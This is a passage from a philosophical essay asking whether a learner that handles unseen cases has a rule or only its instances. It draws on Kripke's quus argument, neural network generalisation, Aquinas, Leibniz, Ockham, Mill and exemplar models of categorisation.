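# Whether a model that generalises a rule possesses the rule or only its instances

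## What it means to have a rule rather than its cases

A rule covers more cases than anyone will ever work through. The rule for addition gives an answer for each of the infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, but any person or machine will add only finitely many of them. Philosophers have asked for centuries whether a learner that handles a new case correctly has the rule itself, or only the cases it has met and some way of extending them to new ones. The same question now arises for neural networks, computer systems that learn from examples and often correctly answer questions that were not among them.

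A woman has done many sums, but never 68 + 57. When asked for the answer, she says 125. She may have already known it, or she may have been able to work it out. Or she may have remembered only other sums, and some similarity between them and this one led her to the right answer.

A rule, as used here, is a finite specification that determines the correct answer for every case in its range. An instance is one case of the rule with its answer. For example, 68 + 57 = 125 is an instance of addition. The specification must be finite to exclude an endless list of sums, which would also determine every answer but which no learner could hold.

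### What she knew before the question

Ordinary usage supports both answers to whether she already knew. The epistemologist Palermos gives an example that supports yes: a person asked "what did you have for breakfast?" need only think and reply, and it would be odd to deny that they knew the answer five seconds earlier, when they were not thinking about it. Palermos also gives an opposite intuition, that people do not know all the phone numbers on their SIM cards, although they could look up any of them. So being able to produce an answer on request is not enough for having known it. Breakfast is also a poor match for the sum, because the person was present at breakfast but the adder has never encountered 68 + 57.

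Philosophers usually distinguish occurrent knowledge, which is before the mind now, from dispositional knowledge, which a person holds but is not now considering. Most of the literature makes this distinction about belief, but it also applies to knowledge, which the traditional analysis treats as a kind of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely has the thought in mind. He has the belief occurrently when he is thinking it and dispositionally the rest of the time, much as "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep.

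Harry formed his opinion of plaid ties some time ago, but the adder has never formed a belief about 68 + 57. Her case needs a further distinction, which Robert Audi drew in "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994). A dispositional belief, such as Harry's opinion, is one that a person already has and can call up from memory. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that the person does not yet have, once the question arises. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, hardly anyone has considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, yet people who hear that he was not will agree at once. The encyclopedia calls this "tacit belief", which suggests that people believed it all along. On Audi's distinction, they were only disposed to believe it, and formed the belief when the question came up.

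Having a rule and having only its cases are hard to tell apart from the outside, because both produce a prompt and confident answer. *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (Frise, 2018) gives a reason to keep the distinction. Memory equips people to represent many things they have never thought of, and it would be absurd to say they already believe all of them. At most, they are disposed to believe them.

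Frise also challenges the other half of the distinction. Psychologists now widely hold that memory strips information down when storing it and rebuilds it at recall, partly from whatever prompted the recollection. Frise argues that if believing something requires a stored representation with that very content, then people have no stored beliefs, or hardly any. The adder would then have to rebuild even the answer to a sum she has done before. But Frise allows that well-memorised facts may survive intact, and 7 + 5 = 12 is among the best memorised, so the contrast between fetching an answer and forming one seems to hold at least for arithmetic.

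Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody stores these beliefs one by one. A common response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Daniel Dennett, is that a person implicitly believes whatever they can quickly derive from their explicit beliefs. But quickness comes in degrees. "Fewer than eleven" is immediate, 68 + 57 takes a second or two, and most people need pencil and paper for 68,417 × 5,729. Somewhere in this range it stops being true that the person already believed the answer, but there is no sharp cutoff.

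The adder is probably best described as having had a disposition to believe that 68 + 57 = 125. But this description doesn't explain what made her ready to produce the answer. A grasp of addition would have made her ready, and a large enough stock of other sums might have done so too.

### Plus and quus

It is tempting to look for the answer in her record, since somebody who has been adding correctly for years has surely been following the rule for addition. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that the record cannot show this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument in detail. Kripke invents a function called quaddition, or "quus", which works as follows:

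- if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, then *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*;
- otherwise, *x* quus *y* = 5.

Suppose that the adder has never added a number as large as 57. There is some such number for everyone, and 57 keeps the example small. Suppose too that she has done every sum from 0 + 0 up to 56 + 56, which is 57 × 57 = 3,249 sums. Plus and quus give the same answer to all of them, but for 68 + 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. A sceptic suggests that she has always meant quus by "plus", so she should answer 5 if she wants to go on as before.

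More practice would not help her, because after any finite run of sums there is a largest number she has added, *N*. A function that agrees with addition when both numbers are no larger than *N*, and gives 5 otherwise, fits the whole run. So does one that gives 6 or 7 instead. There are infinitely many such rivals to addition, and her record is equally good evidence for all of them. The same problem arises without such an artificial-looking break. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a philosopher's blog post from 2025, gives the example of a child who continues 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111. The child is doing something perfectly definite, which is listing the roots of the equation (*x* − 1)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 5)(*x* − 7)(*x* − 111) = 0.

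Kripke considers the natural objection that people learn addition as a procedure (line up the columns, add the digits, carry the one) rather than as a list of results. His sceptic responds by asking the same question about the procedure. The adder has carried the one only finitely many times, so "carry" might have meant "carry, unless one of the numbers has reached 57". Any instruction has only finitely many past applications, so it leaves the same room for deviant readings.

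Kripke calls the hypothesis that someone means quus wild, and says that anyone who proposed it sincerely would be crazy. He accepts that the hypothesis is false and asks what makes it false.

The sceptic doubts that any fact makes it true that the adder meant addition. This differs from the doubt of an examiner who has seen a few of the adder's answers and may be unsure what she has learned, since more answers, or a look at her working, would reduce that doubt. The sceptic grants that the adder remembers her past perfectly and has access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. If she still cannot point to a fact that made addition what she meant, it cannot be because the fact is hidden from her, so the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. The challenge begins with what she meant in the past but extends to the present, because if nothing made her an adder yesterday, nothing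 makes her one today. Paul Boghossian reads the argument this way, as a question about what the facts are and not about how anyone could know them. Hannah Ginsborg disagrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but on either reading the question of what fact makes someone an adder needs an answer.

Kripke sets two requirements for any candidate for the fact that she means addition. It must distinguish addition from quaddition and all similar functions by fixing the right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody will ever add. It must also show what justifies her in answering 125. Hardly anyone disputes the first requirement, but philosophers have disagreed for forty years about what the second means. Kripke thought that her dispositions to answer met neither requirement.

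### Networks, training and unseen cases

Everything so far applies to a machine that has learned to add, and with a machine we can say exactly which cases it has been given.

A neural network is in effect a very long arithmetical formula. The input, say 68 and 57 coded as strings of numbers, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of its connections, called weights, then adds up the results, applies a simple fixed operation and passes the outcome on. The weights determine how the network responds to each input. They start out more or less random, and so do the answers. Each training step feeds the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This is often repeated millions of times. Nobody writes the rule for addition into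 the network. An unseen case is an input that was not among the training examples, and researchers usually obtain some by holding back part of their data.

The whole numbers from 0 to 99 make 10,000 ordered pairs. Suppose a researcher trains a network to add, using 5,000 of these pairs chosen at random, and keeps the other 5,000 for testing. If the network only memorised, it would amount to a table with 5,000 rows, none of them for a test pair. Its best single guess for the test pairs would be 99, the most common sum, which is right for about one pair in a hundred. So a network that gets nearly all the test pairs right must have something that a bare table lacks. This argument seems sound, provided that the test pairs were absent from training. That is easy to ensure in a small experiment and much harder with a language model, a network trained on enormous quantities of text.

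The network may have more than the table and still fall well short of addition. If 57 + 68 was among the training pairs, the network could answer 68 + 57 by swapping the numbers. If the training pairs included 68 + 56 = 124 and 68 + 58 = 126, it could get 125 by averaging the two answers. These methods need only stored cases and some measure of which cases are close together, and when half of all the pairs are stored, there is nearly always a close one. A network using them could get a perfect score on the test and still be unable to add 6,800 and 5,700.

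A perfect score on all 10,000 pairs would not solve the quus problem, because the score fits addition and every other function that matches addition up to 99 but differs from 100 onwards. That possibility was only philosophical for the adder, but it is a practical worry for a network, because training on small numbers does not guarantee sensible behaviour on large ones. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that a language model is always following some enormously complicated rule specified by its weights, and that the difficulty is to say when and why that rule amounts to a simple one like multiplication.

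The same post compares language models with schoolchildren. It reports that o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now long out of date, multiplied four-digit numbers by four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% right when multiplying six digits by eight. The lower score suggests that the model lacks the rule, but nobody gives a nine-year-old problems that large. If she can multiply four digits by four, her teacher says that she can multiply, even though the model could give the same answers. The teacher may also be relying on the child's written working, or on what children are generally like. The post argues that exam scores are poor evidence of a rule in either case, although testing gives people the practical assurance they need about pupils and computer chips.

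Philosophers have offered five main accounts of what it means for a learner that goes beyond its cases to have a rule. The first holds that the learner has only its stored instances and a sense of likeness between them, and that talk of a rule adds nothing to these. The second identifies having the rule with a disposition to give the right answer to whatever case comes up. The third identifies it with a single inner state or mechanism that produces all the answers. The fourth holds that no material thing can grasp a rule with unlimited reach, so only an immaterial mind can have one. The fifth holds that to have a rule is to be subject to a standard of correctness, by which an answer can be wrong however strongly the learner is inclined to give it.

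## Aquinas on knowing infinitely many cases

Aristotle raised the adder's problem with pairs instead of sums. In the first chapter of the *Posterior Analytics*, his treatise on proof and scientific knowledge, someone asks a man whether he knows that every pair is even. The man says yes. The questioner then produces a pair that the man did not know existed, say two pebbles in a closed hand. The man can hardly have known that this pair was even, though he had just claimed to know that every pair is.

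Aristotle reports that some people avoided the difficulty by narrowing the claim. On their account, the man knows only that whatever he knows to be a pair is even. Aristotle objects that nobody proves anything of that kind. An arithmetician's proof is about every number, not only the numbers the student has met. The narrower claim would also make the man's knowledge close to a list of the pairs he has come across, which would grow with each new pair.

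Aristotle's own answer uses a triangle. A student knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles. His teacher shows him a figure inscribed in a semicircle, and as soon as he recognises it as a triangle, he also knows what its angles add up to. Aristotle says that before then the student knew this universally but not without qualification. The Latin version that the Logic Museum prints beside the Greek has *universaliter* for "universally" and *simpliciter* for "without qualification". Without this distinction, Aristotle thinks, we are stuck with the dilemma in Plato's *Meno*, that a person can learn either nothing or only what he already knows. He thinks a man can already know, in one sense, what he is learning, and that this would be strange only if he knew it in exactly the sense in which he was learning it.

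Even a person who knows the general truth and recognises the case may fail to put them together. In the *Prior Analytics* (English text at Ellopos), Aristotle describes a man who knows that every mule is sterile and that the animal in front of him is a mule, but still thinks it is pregnant because he has not considered the two facts together. Aristotle therefore separates three senses of "know": having knowledge of the universal, having the knowledge that belongs to the particular thing, and actually using the knowledge one has.

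Aristotle draws a related distinction in *De Anima*, his treatise on the soul (book II, chapter 5). Any human being is a knower in the weak sense that human beings can learn. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower in a stronger sense, since he can think about it whenever he likes if nothing prevents him. Someone who is recognising this letter A is a knower in the fullest sense. Learning grammar takes teaching, which changes the learner. Recognising an A after that takes no further teaching, and Aristotle hesitates to call it a change at all. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, makes the same point about the senses in his commentary on the chapter (reproduced on Aquinas.cc). He says that when someone who can already see begins to see something, we do not, strictly speaking, call this being altered.

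Medieval philosophers called the grammarian's state a habit (*habitus*), in a sense that has little to do with habits such as biting one's nails. According to *Are Cognitive Habits in the Intellect?* (Hartman, 2018), once Socrates has thought about cats, he has acquired a habit that lets him think about them again when he wants to, and more easily than before. Aquinas took this habit to be a lasting quality of the intellect, midway between a bare capacity to think and actual thinking. It corresponds roughly to dispositional knowledge, and actual thinking to occurrent knowledge.

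The person who can add is hard to place among Aristotle's grades. She knows addition as the grammarian knows grammar. But she has never thought that 68 + 57 = 125, so she has no acquired ability to think it *again*, though nobody has to teach it to her. Aquinas dealt with cases like hers when he asked whether a human being could know infinitely many things.

### Why nobody has a habit of infinitely many things

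Aquinas makes his argument in the *Summa Theologiae*, a textbook divided into articles. In each article he poses a question, lists objections to his answer, argues for that answer and then replies to the objections. The article on the infinite is the second in *Question 86. What our intellect knows in material things*, which is available in English on New Advent, a Catholic reference site.

Aquinas uses "the infinite" as Aristotle did, to mean something from which there is always more to take, however much one has taken. Tapp (2016), in *Infinity in Aquinas' Doctrine of God*, explains the distinction behind this definition. A thing is potentially infinite if it can grow step by step past any finite size, and actually infinite if it is already larger than every finite size. Aristotle held that nothing in nature is actually infinite, but he allowed that things could be potentially infinite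 in number, because one can keep dividing a line without reaching a last division. Aquinas agreed, and was stricter about this than the Islamic philosophers Avicenna and Algazel.

Aquinas begins from the principle that a power of knowing fits its object. He thinks the proper object of the human intellect is the nature of material things. Infinity exists in material things only potentially, as one thing after another, so it can exist in the mind only in the same way. We consider one thing, then the next, and however many we have understood, we could always understand one more.

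He then argues that nobody can know the infinite actually, meaning all at once. The intellect can think of several things at once only through a single *species*. This is his term for the form by which the mind grasps a kind of thing, after setting aside what is peculiar to the individuals the senses present. No one species can represent the infinite, because whatever it represented would be whole and complete, and the infinite never is. So a person could know the infinite only part by part. To know it actually, he would have to finish counting its parts, which is impossible.

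The argument about habits matters more for the adder. We acquire habitual knowledge by actually considering things. To have a habit of infinitely many things, "distinctly known", we would already have to have considered all of them one after another, which is impossible. So we can know the infinite only potentially, neither actually nor habitually.

Aquinas answers the objection that an intellect can hold infinitely many pieces of knowledge at once because one does not crowd out another. In New Advent's *Question 54. The distinction of habits*, he accepts that the intellect can know many things together habitually, though not actually, but replies that it still had to acquire them one at a time. The limit therefore comes from how the learner acquires knowledge, and a memory with unlimited room would not remove it.

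A modern reader will probably object to the claim that the infinite cannot be whole and complete. Tapp discusses another of Aquinas's arguments against infinite things in nature, which is that God ordered everything by number, as the Book of Wisdom says, and there are no infinite numbers. Tapp notes that this argument looks sound only until someone has a consistent theory of infinite numbers, such as Georg Cantor's set theory. Mathematicians now treat the whole numbers as a single completed set and reason about it as one object. This does seem to damage the argument that no single idea could represent the infinite. But it does not affect the argument about habits, because a student who has mastered the idea of the set of all sums has not thereby considered any of them, and still has to work out 68,417 + 5,729.

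### What "confusedly" means

Numbers were a particular problem for Aquinas because he held that the intellect naturally knows kinds, and he counted each number as a separate kind. Since there are infinitely many kinds of number and figure, an objector could say that the intellect knows infinitely many kinds.

Aquinas replies that the intellect gets its kinds from images in the imagination, and nobody has imagined all the numbers. We can know numbers we have never imagined, but only "in a general way and in their universal principles", which is to know them, in New Advent's translation, "potentially and confusedly". "Confusedly" here means without telling one from another, not in a muddled way, and the Latin word suggests things poured together. Someone who understands that the whole numbers go on by ones already knows, for example, that another number follows 68,417. But he knows this about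 every whole number alike, and he does not distinguish 68,417 from the others until he thinks of it in particular.

Another objector argues that the intellect is not a bodily organ, so its power must be infinite and it must be able to know an infinite object. Aquinas agrees. The intellect's power is unlimited in that matter does not confine it, and it can know a universal, such as human nature, which extends to infinitely many individuals. James Ross, a twentieth-century philosopher in Aquinas's tradition, built an argument about machines on ideas of this kind. Aquinas seems to have seen no conflict between his reply and the rest of the article, and there is none if we distinguish how many things a piece of knowledge applies to from how finely it distinguishes them. The universal "man" applies to infinitely many men, but it does not enable anyone to tell Socrates from Plato.

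His account of God's knowledge confirms this reading. In an earlier part of the *Summa*, *Whether God can know infinite things?* (online at the Christian Classics Ethereal Library), Aquinas says that what a knower knows depends on the form by which he knows it. A sense image is a likeness of one individual and gives knowledge of that individual only. The intellect's idea of man is a likeness of what all men share, so through it we know infinitely many men "in a certain way", but only as sharing a nature and not as different from one another. God knows things through the divine essence, which Aquinas takes to be a sufficient likeness of everything that exists or could exist, including what is peculiar to each thing. God therefore knows infinitely many things as distinct, and knows them all at once rather than by counting through them.

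Aquinas holds that God knows separately each sum that would be on an endless list. Humans, in his view, must rely on something general that covers all the sums without presenting any of them.

### One habit and many conclusions

In another passage of the *Summa*, Aquinas seems to grant human learners more than this. In CCEL's *Whether one habit is made up of many habits?*, he considers an objection about sciences such as geometry and arithmetic. According to the objection, learning one conclusion is enough to give a person a habit of scientific knowledge. Since a science contains many conclusions, it seems that the habit of arithmetic must be made up of smaller habits, one for each conclusion.

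Aquinas holds that a habit is a simple quality, not a bundle, and that it extends to many things only because they are related to some one thing, such as a common nature or principle. Somebody who proves a first conclusion already has the habit of the science, though imperfectly. When he proves a second, he does not gain a second habit. His existing habit becomes more perfect and covers more, because the conclusions of a science are connected and "one flows from another". By proof Aquinas means demonstration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Demonstration* explains as a deduction that gives knowledge of why something is the case, and not only that it is.

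This looks hard to reconcile with the article on the infinite. Arithmetic has infinitely many truths. If a single habit covers them all, anyone who has learned arithmetic seems to have habitual knowledge of infinitely many things, which Aquinas says is impossible.

The conflict mostly disappears when we consider how the habit grows. Aquinas says that it increases in extent with each new conclusion, which it could not do if it had covered everything from the start. At any given time it covers the finitely many conclusions that the learner has proved, but there is no upper limit on their number. The habit is therefore infinite only in the sense that Aquinas allows, which is that one can always add to it.

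But this leaves out the learner's readiness for the next conclusion. A student who has proved twenty theorems is better prepared to prove the twenty-first than someone who has proved none, and presumably his habit has something to do with it. Aquinas writes that we cannot know unimagined numbers actually or habitually except in their universal principles, and that to know them in this way is to know them potentially. The natural reading is that one state can be habitual knowledge of one thing and potential knowledge of another. The student has habitual knowledge of the principles, because he has considered them, and the same state gives him potential knowledge of the theorems he has not reached. Aquinas does not spell this out, but it makes the two passages consistent, and it is hard to see what else he could have meant by "in their universal principles".

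Aquinas also holds that two people who reach the same conclusion by different proofs have different habits. The astronomer and the physicist both prove that the earth is round. The astronomer does it by mathematics, from the shapes of eclipses, and the physicist does it from the movement of heavy bodies toward the centre. Aquinas says in New Advent's text that their habits differ because the whole force of a proof depends on the means by which it is made. By the same reasoning, a person who adds by carrying and a person who averages nearby sums would have different habits even if their answers always matched, and an examiner who looked only at the answers would miss the difference.

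Other medieval philosophers rejected parts of this picture. William of Ockham preferred many habits to Aquinas's one. Durand of Saint-Pourçain and Prosper de Reggio Emilia, whose arguments Hartman reconstructs, denied that there are any habits in the intellect at all. One of their arguments was that people lose habits over time, which does not seem fitting for something in an immaterial intellect. Their main argument was that such habits are unnecessary. A habit in the intellect would determine which thought a person has (cats, say, and not dogs) and make the thought come easily, but they held that a bodily power that stores things and presents them to the intellect can do both. Prosper placed this power at the back of the brain's first ventricle and supplied a drawing.

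Durand's account of reasoning fits the adder quite well. He says the intellect arrives at knowledge when it is presented with self-evident principles and then, in order, with the things that follow from them. Once memory holds these firmly, the intellect easily does the same sort of thing again. On this view, the adder remembers some steps and has a mind that can follow them, and her grasp of addition is not an additional state of her intellect. The argument from economy is a good one against positing a quality that does nothing. It does not show that she has stored the answer to 68 + 57, and Durand doesn't claim that she has. Items also enter memory one at a time, so Aquinas's limit applies to memory too.

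### The adder's sum

Aquinas never discusses a rule for generating results. He writes about numbers and figures as kinds of thing, about natures that many individuals share, and about sciences and their conclusions. Applying his view to addition therefore requires carefully reconstructing what he might have said.

Suppose again that the adder has done all 3,249 sums of numbers below 57 and remembers every result. She then has habitual knowledge of those results. She also has habitual knowledge of how to add, which she acquired by learning and using the procedure. She has never considered 68 + 57, so she has no habitual knowledge that it makes 125. She knows it potentially, in the principles of addition, and confusedly, because those principles apply to every other sum in the same way. When she works it out, she knows it actually. If she remembers it afterwards, she has habitual knowledge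 of that result too.

A two-year-old knows potentially that 68 + 57 = 125, since he can grow up and learn to add. Someone who can add but hasn't worked out this sum also knows it potentially, but Aristotle puts her knowledge in a higher grade because she already has the principles and only has to use them.

Aquinas's habit corresponds to Audi's dispositional belief, and his potential knowledge through principles corresponds to Audi's disposition to believe. The match is not exact, because Audi was writing about belief and Aquinas about a demanding sort of knowledge that includes reasons, but both would deny that the adder already had the answer 125.

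Aquinas gives an argument for drawing the line where he does, and his line is also clear. Quickness gave no definite place to stop among the beliefs that follow from there being eight planets, but Aquinas would ask which of them the adder has ever considered. If the thought that there are fewer than five hundred planets had never crossed her mind, he would have to say that she knew it only in its principles. That sounds grudging for something so obvious, which most people would say she already knew. Having once considered something is also not enough for habitual knowledge, because people forget, so his test shows only what she cannot know habitually.

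Aquinas also adds a claim about what her readiness to answer rests on. Audi's distinction leaves open whether it rests on a grasp of addition or on a large stock of remembered sums. For Aquinas, a person knows a case she has not met in its principles only if she has those principles. Someone who relied on resemblance to remembered sums would be ready to answer, but not in the way he describes.

Addition differs from most of Aquinas's universals in a way that causes trouble for the reconstruction. "Every pair is even" attributes the same property to each pair, so once the man has seen that the pebbles are a pair, he can conclude that they are even without working anything else out. The same is true of the student and the triangle. But the answer to an addition depends on the numbers. The adder sees immediately that 68 + 57 is a sum, but from this she knows only that it has some answer. The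 principle she knows must therefore include a way of getting from the numbers to the result. A reconstruction should probably rest mainly on Aquinas's account of sciences, in which one conclusion follows from another, because it fits addition better than his account of how the universal "man" extends to all men.

Aquinas still does not answer Kripke, because he explains how far someone's knowledge of addition reaches but assumes that addition is what she knows. He might reply that the many cases under a habit must be related to some one thing, and that quaddition lacks this unity because it gives different answers from addition once either number reaches 57. The sceptic would then ask what makes addition more unified, given that every sum she has done fits both.

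### Leibniz on the reason that continues

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz came closer to the idea of a generative rule. He wrote his *New Essays on Human Understanding* around 1704 as a reply to John Locke. It is a dialogue in which Philalethes speaks for Locke and Theophilus for Leibniz. Locke traced the idea of infinity to the mind's ability to keep adding. According to the historian of philosophy Antonio Lamarra, Locke thought the mind can extend its ideas of number, space and time in series without end, but can have no positive idea of an infinite series, because any actual mental image is finite.

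In the modernised English version at Early Modern Texts, Philalethes says that we get the idea of infinite space from finding that our power to enlarge our idea of space never changes. Theophilus says this is because the same principle applies at every stage. He takes a straight line and doubles it. The new line is perfectly similar to the old one, so it too can be doubled, and however many times this is repeated, nothing prevents another doubling. We can therefore see, without carrying out the process, that it will never stop.

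Aquinas said that the mind can always understand one more thing. This is a fact about the mind's power, and someone could discover it just by never failing to understand the next thing. Leibniz says that we also understand *why* there is always one more, because the same reason applies again after each step. A person who sees this knows something definite about steps she will never take, and she only has to grasp something finite to know it. Similarly, he says that repeatedly adding one length of time to another gives us the notion of eternity only if we also think of a single principle that takes us from each stage to the next.

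Leibniz agreed with Aquinas that no infinite number or infinite line exists as a completed whole. There are infinitely many things only in the sense that there are always more than one can specify. They disagreed about where the idea of the infinite comes from. Aquinas thought that the intellect gets its ideas from what the senses provide. Leibniz held that our ability to think of doubling a line endlessly must come from within us, because we only ever experience lines of particular lengths.

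The same contrast appears in an exchange about the names of numbers. Philalethes says that people can count by repeatedly adding a unit and giving each new number a name, for as long as they can remember the names. Theophilus replies that nobody would get far like this, because an entirely new name for every number would overload the memory. The names have to follow an order and repeat according to a progression. In English, somebody who has learned the words up to twenty and the names of the tens can produce "sixty-eight" without having heard it. Anybody who counts to a thousand already relies on something that takes less memory than storing each name separately.

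In the preface to *New Essays*, Leibniz argued that instances fall short in another way. The senses give us only instances, and no number of them proves that something must always be so. The Greeks and Romans always found that day turned into night within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to conclude that this happens everywhere, since it does not in the far north. Leibniz thought animals reason only from such experience. In a later chapter, he wrote that a beast expects a similar event in a case that looks similar, without knowing whether the same reason holds, and that people who go by experience alone do the same.

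This separates two adders who would look the same under Aristotle's puzzle. One answers 125 because similar sums have had similar answers. The other sees that each column of digits requires the same steps as the column before it, with at most a one carried over, so the method works for numbers of any length. They may give identical answers for years, but only the second has a reason to trust her method with numbers far larger than any she has added.

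Kripke's sceptic would question the word "same". Leibniz's line is a well-chosen example because a line and its double differ only in length. Numbers differ in other ways too, as Leibniz points out in the chapter before the one on infinity, where he corrects Philalethes for saying that they differ only in being greater or smaller. Nine is divisible by three but eleven is not, five is odd but six is even, and four is a square but eight is not. So 57 is not perfectly similar to 56, and someone who meant quus could say that it differs in the respect that matters for "plus". The adder can reply that being 57 makes no difference to adding only by relying on her knowledge of what adding is, which is what the sceptic asked her to establish.

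## The view that only cases are needed

Some philosophers and psychologists have held that a learner needs only a stock of cases and some way of extending them to new ones. Leibniz thought that someone who answers 125 because similar sums have had similar answers is reasoning as animals do, but they have seen nothing wrong with this, and some have thought that people do little else.

### Ockham's heap of habits

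Aquinas's single habit of arithmetic grew with each new conclusion. Henry of Ghent, who taught theology in Paris soon after Aquinas's death, went much further. According to Duns Scotus, in *Ordinatio II/D3/P2Q3*, Henry held that an angel understands every kind of thing through one habit, which would be enough even if there were infinitely many kinds for the angel to go through one after another. Scotus objected that representing two kinds distinctly takes more perfection than representing one, just as carrying two weights takes more strength, so a habit that represented infinitely many would have to be infinitely perfect, which no created thing is. He was asking how an angel could know each kind distinctly. Instructions for adding don't get longer as they cover more sums, but they don't present each sum distinctly, so they aren't a clear counterexample to his argument.

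William of Ockham, by contrast, divided a science into many habits. He held that acts of thinking differ as their objects differ, and that habits differ as the acts do. Strictly speaking, a person knows a whole proposition, so each conclusion has its own habit. Ockham argues that someone can be wrong about one conclusion of metaphysics while knowing another. The error rules out knowing the first conclusion but not the second. If the two pieces of knowledge were of the same kind, whatever ruled out one would rule out the other, so they must differ in kind. He concludes that a science is a single thing only loosely, as a heap of stones or a kingdom is. The kingdom is probably the better comparison, because the conclusions of a science have a definite order.

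The same argument applies to sums. A child may know that 7 + 8 = 15 and believe that 9 + 6 = 14, so on Ockham's principles she has a habit for the first sum but not for the second.

Ockham, however, did not hold that only cases are needed, since some of the habits he describes are habits of general principles. Such a habit leads directly to thinking of the principle, which helps bring about the thought of a first conclusion, which in turn helps bring about the thought of a second. The adder's heap would therefore include the principles of addition as well as particular sums. Someone who thinks only cases are needed would have to remove the principles or show that they have no effect.

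### Mill on reasoning without generalities

John Stuart Mill argued that general statements add nothing to the evidence for a conclusion about a particular case. In *A System of Logic* (1843), book II, chapter 3, he considers the argument that all men are mortal, the Duke of Wellington is a man, and therefore the Duke, who was still alive at the time, is mortal. Our evidence that all men are mortal consists of the deaths of particular people. If those deaths are good enough evidence about all men, they are good enough evidence about the Duke, and we can infer his mortality directly from them. If they are not, adding a general statement does not make them better evidence.

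Mill concludes that "all inference is from particulars to particulars". In his view, a general statement records inferences we have already made and gives us a short formula for making more. A child who has burnt his fingers keeps them out of the fire without ever having thought of the general rule that fire burns. Mill says that all such reasoning has the same pattern: certain individuals have some attribute, a new individual resembles them in other ways, and so it has that attribute too. He still thinks general statements are worth making, because someone who has to assert a conclusion about all men is more likely to remember a counterexample than someone thinking about only one man.

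This would resolve Aristotle's puzzle about the pebbles, since the man could go straight from the pairs he had met to the pair in the closed hand. Mill also had an answer to Aristotle's point about proof. He thought that arithmetic rests on experience, and that the definition of a number states an observed fact about how collections can be divided and put together. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Gottlob Frege asked what observed fact the definition of 777,864 could state.

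Frege's question is a serious problem for Mill's account of large sums. Nobody has learned what 68,417 + 5,729 makes by seeing two heaps of those sizes combined. We get the answer from what Mill would call a short formula. He can say that people arrived at the formula through experience with small collections. But a formula that gives the answer to sums nobody has seen is very close to what other people mean by a rule, and it is hard to see how we could do large sums without one.

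### Classifying by remembered examples

Mill did not say how to measure resemblance, or what to do when a new case resembles old ones that support different conclusions. Psychologists answered both questions with exemplar models, which store individual examples and compare each new item with them. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an influential one in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978).

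In their model, an item has several features, and each feature has a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a mismatch on it matters. The similarity of two items is the product of these numbers for all the features on which they differ. Items that differ on nothing have similarity 1. The probability that a learner puts a new item *x* in category A is

P(A | *x*) = (total similarity of *x* to the stored members of A) ÷ (total similarity of *x* to all stored items).

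Suppose someone remembers four mushrooms, two poisonous and two edible, and finds a new one that is red, small and plain. Let every mismatch count as 0.2.

| Remembered mushroom | Kind | Differs from the new one in | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, large, spotted | poisonous | size, spots | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| red, small, spotted | poisonous | spots | 0.2 |
| brown, large, plain | edible | colour, size | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
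| brown, small, spotted | edible | colour, spots | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

The poisonous mushrooms' similarities to the new mushroom add up to 0.24, and those of all four mushrooms add up to 0.32. The learner therefore judges the new mushroom poisonous with probability 0.24 ÷ 0.32 = 0.75. She uses only her memories of the four mushrooms and a way of comparing them with a fifth, and has no belief about red mushrooms in general.

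Robert Nosofsky extended the model in 1986 to features that vary continuously, such as length. In his version, similarity is *e*^(−*cd*), where *d* is the distance between two items and *c* controls how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. The distance is a weighted sum of the differences on each feature, and each weight represents how much attention the learner gives that feature.

Medin and Schaffer tested their exemplar model against the theory that people remember a typical member of each category. They taught people to sort figures with four features into two categories. One figure shared three of the four typical features of its category, and another shared only two. That theory predicts that the first should be easier to learn. But the second closely resembled two other members of its own category and none of the opposite category, while the first closely resembled members of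 the opposite category. People made fewer errors with the second figure, as the exemplar model predicts.

This is good evidence against theories based on typical members but weaker evidence against theories based on rules. In 1994 Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley showed that a model storing a simple rule and a few exceptions can also account for such results.

### Beyond the largest case

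Exemplar models have more trouble when the answer is a quantity. The obvious method is to average the stored answers, giving more weight to more similar cases. Suppose the adder has stored all 3,249 sums of numbers below 57. Her largest stored answer is 56 + 56 = 112. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so averaging can't give her 125.

In *Extrapolation* (1997), Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel taught people to predict one quantity from another. They trained people on examples from the middle of the range, then tested them on values above and below those examples. People continued the trend instead of repeating the last answers they had learned. They were fairly accurate when the relation was a straight line and less accurate when it was a curve.

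The errors on curves also did not fit the idea that people had learned the function itself, so the three psychologists proposed that people store examples, find the nearest one, and draw a straight line from it using its neighbours. The adder could work out 68 + 57 in this way. Her answers go up by 1 whenever either number does, so she can start from 56 + 56 = 112, add 12 to get from 56 to 68, and add 1 to get from 56 to 57, which gives 125.

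The same method fails for multiplication. Near 56 × 56 = 3,136, the answer changes by about 56 for each unit added to either number. The straight-line estimate for 68 × 57 is therefore 3,136 + 13 × 56 = 3,864, but the correct answer is 3,876. The method works for addition because sums rise in a straight line. So the model still uses stored cases, but the step that extends them relies on a small general assumption that happens to be true of addition.

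### How a language model makes new nouns

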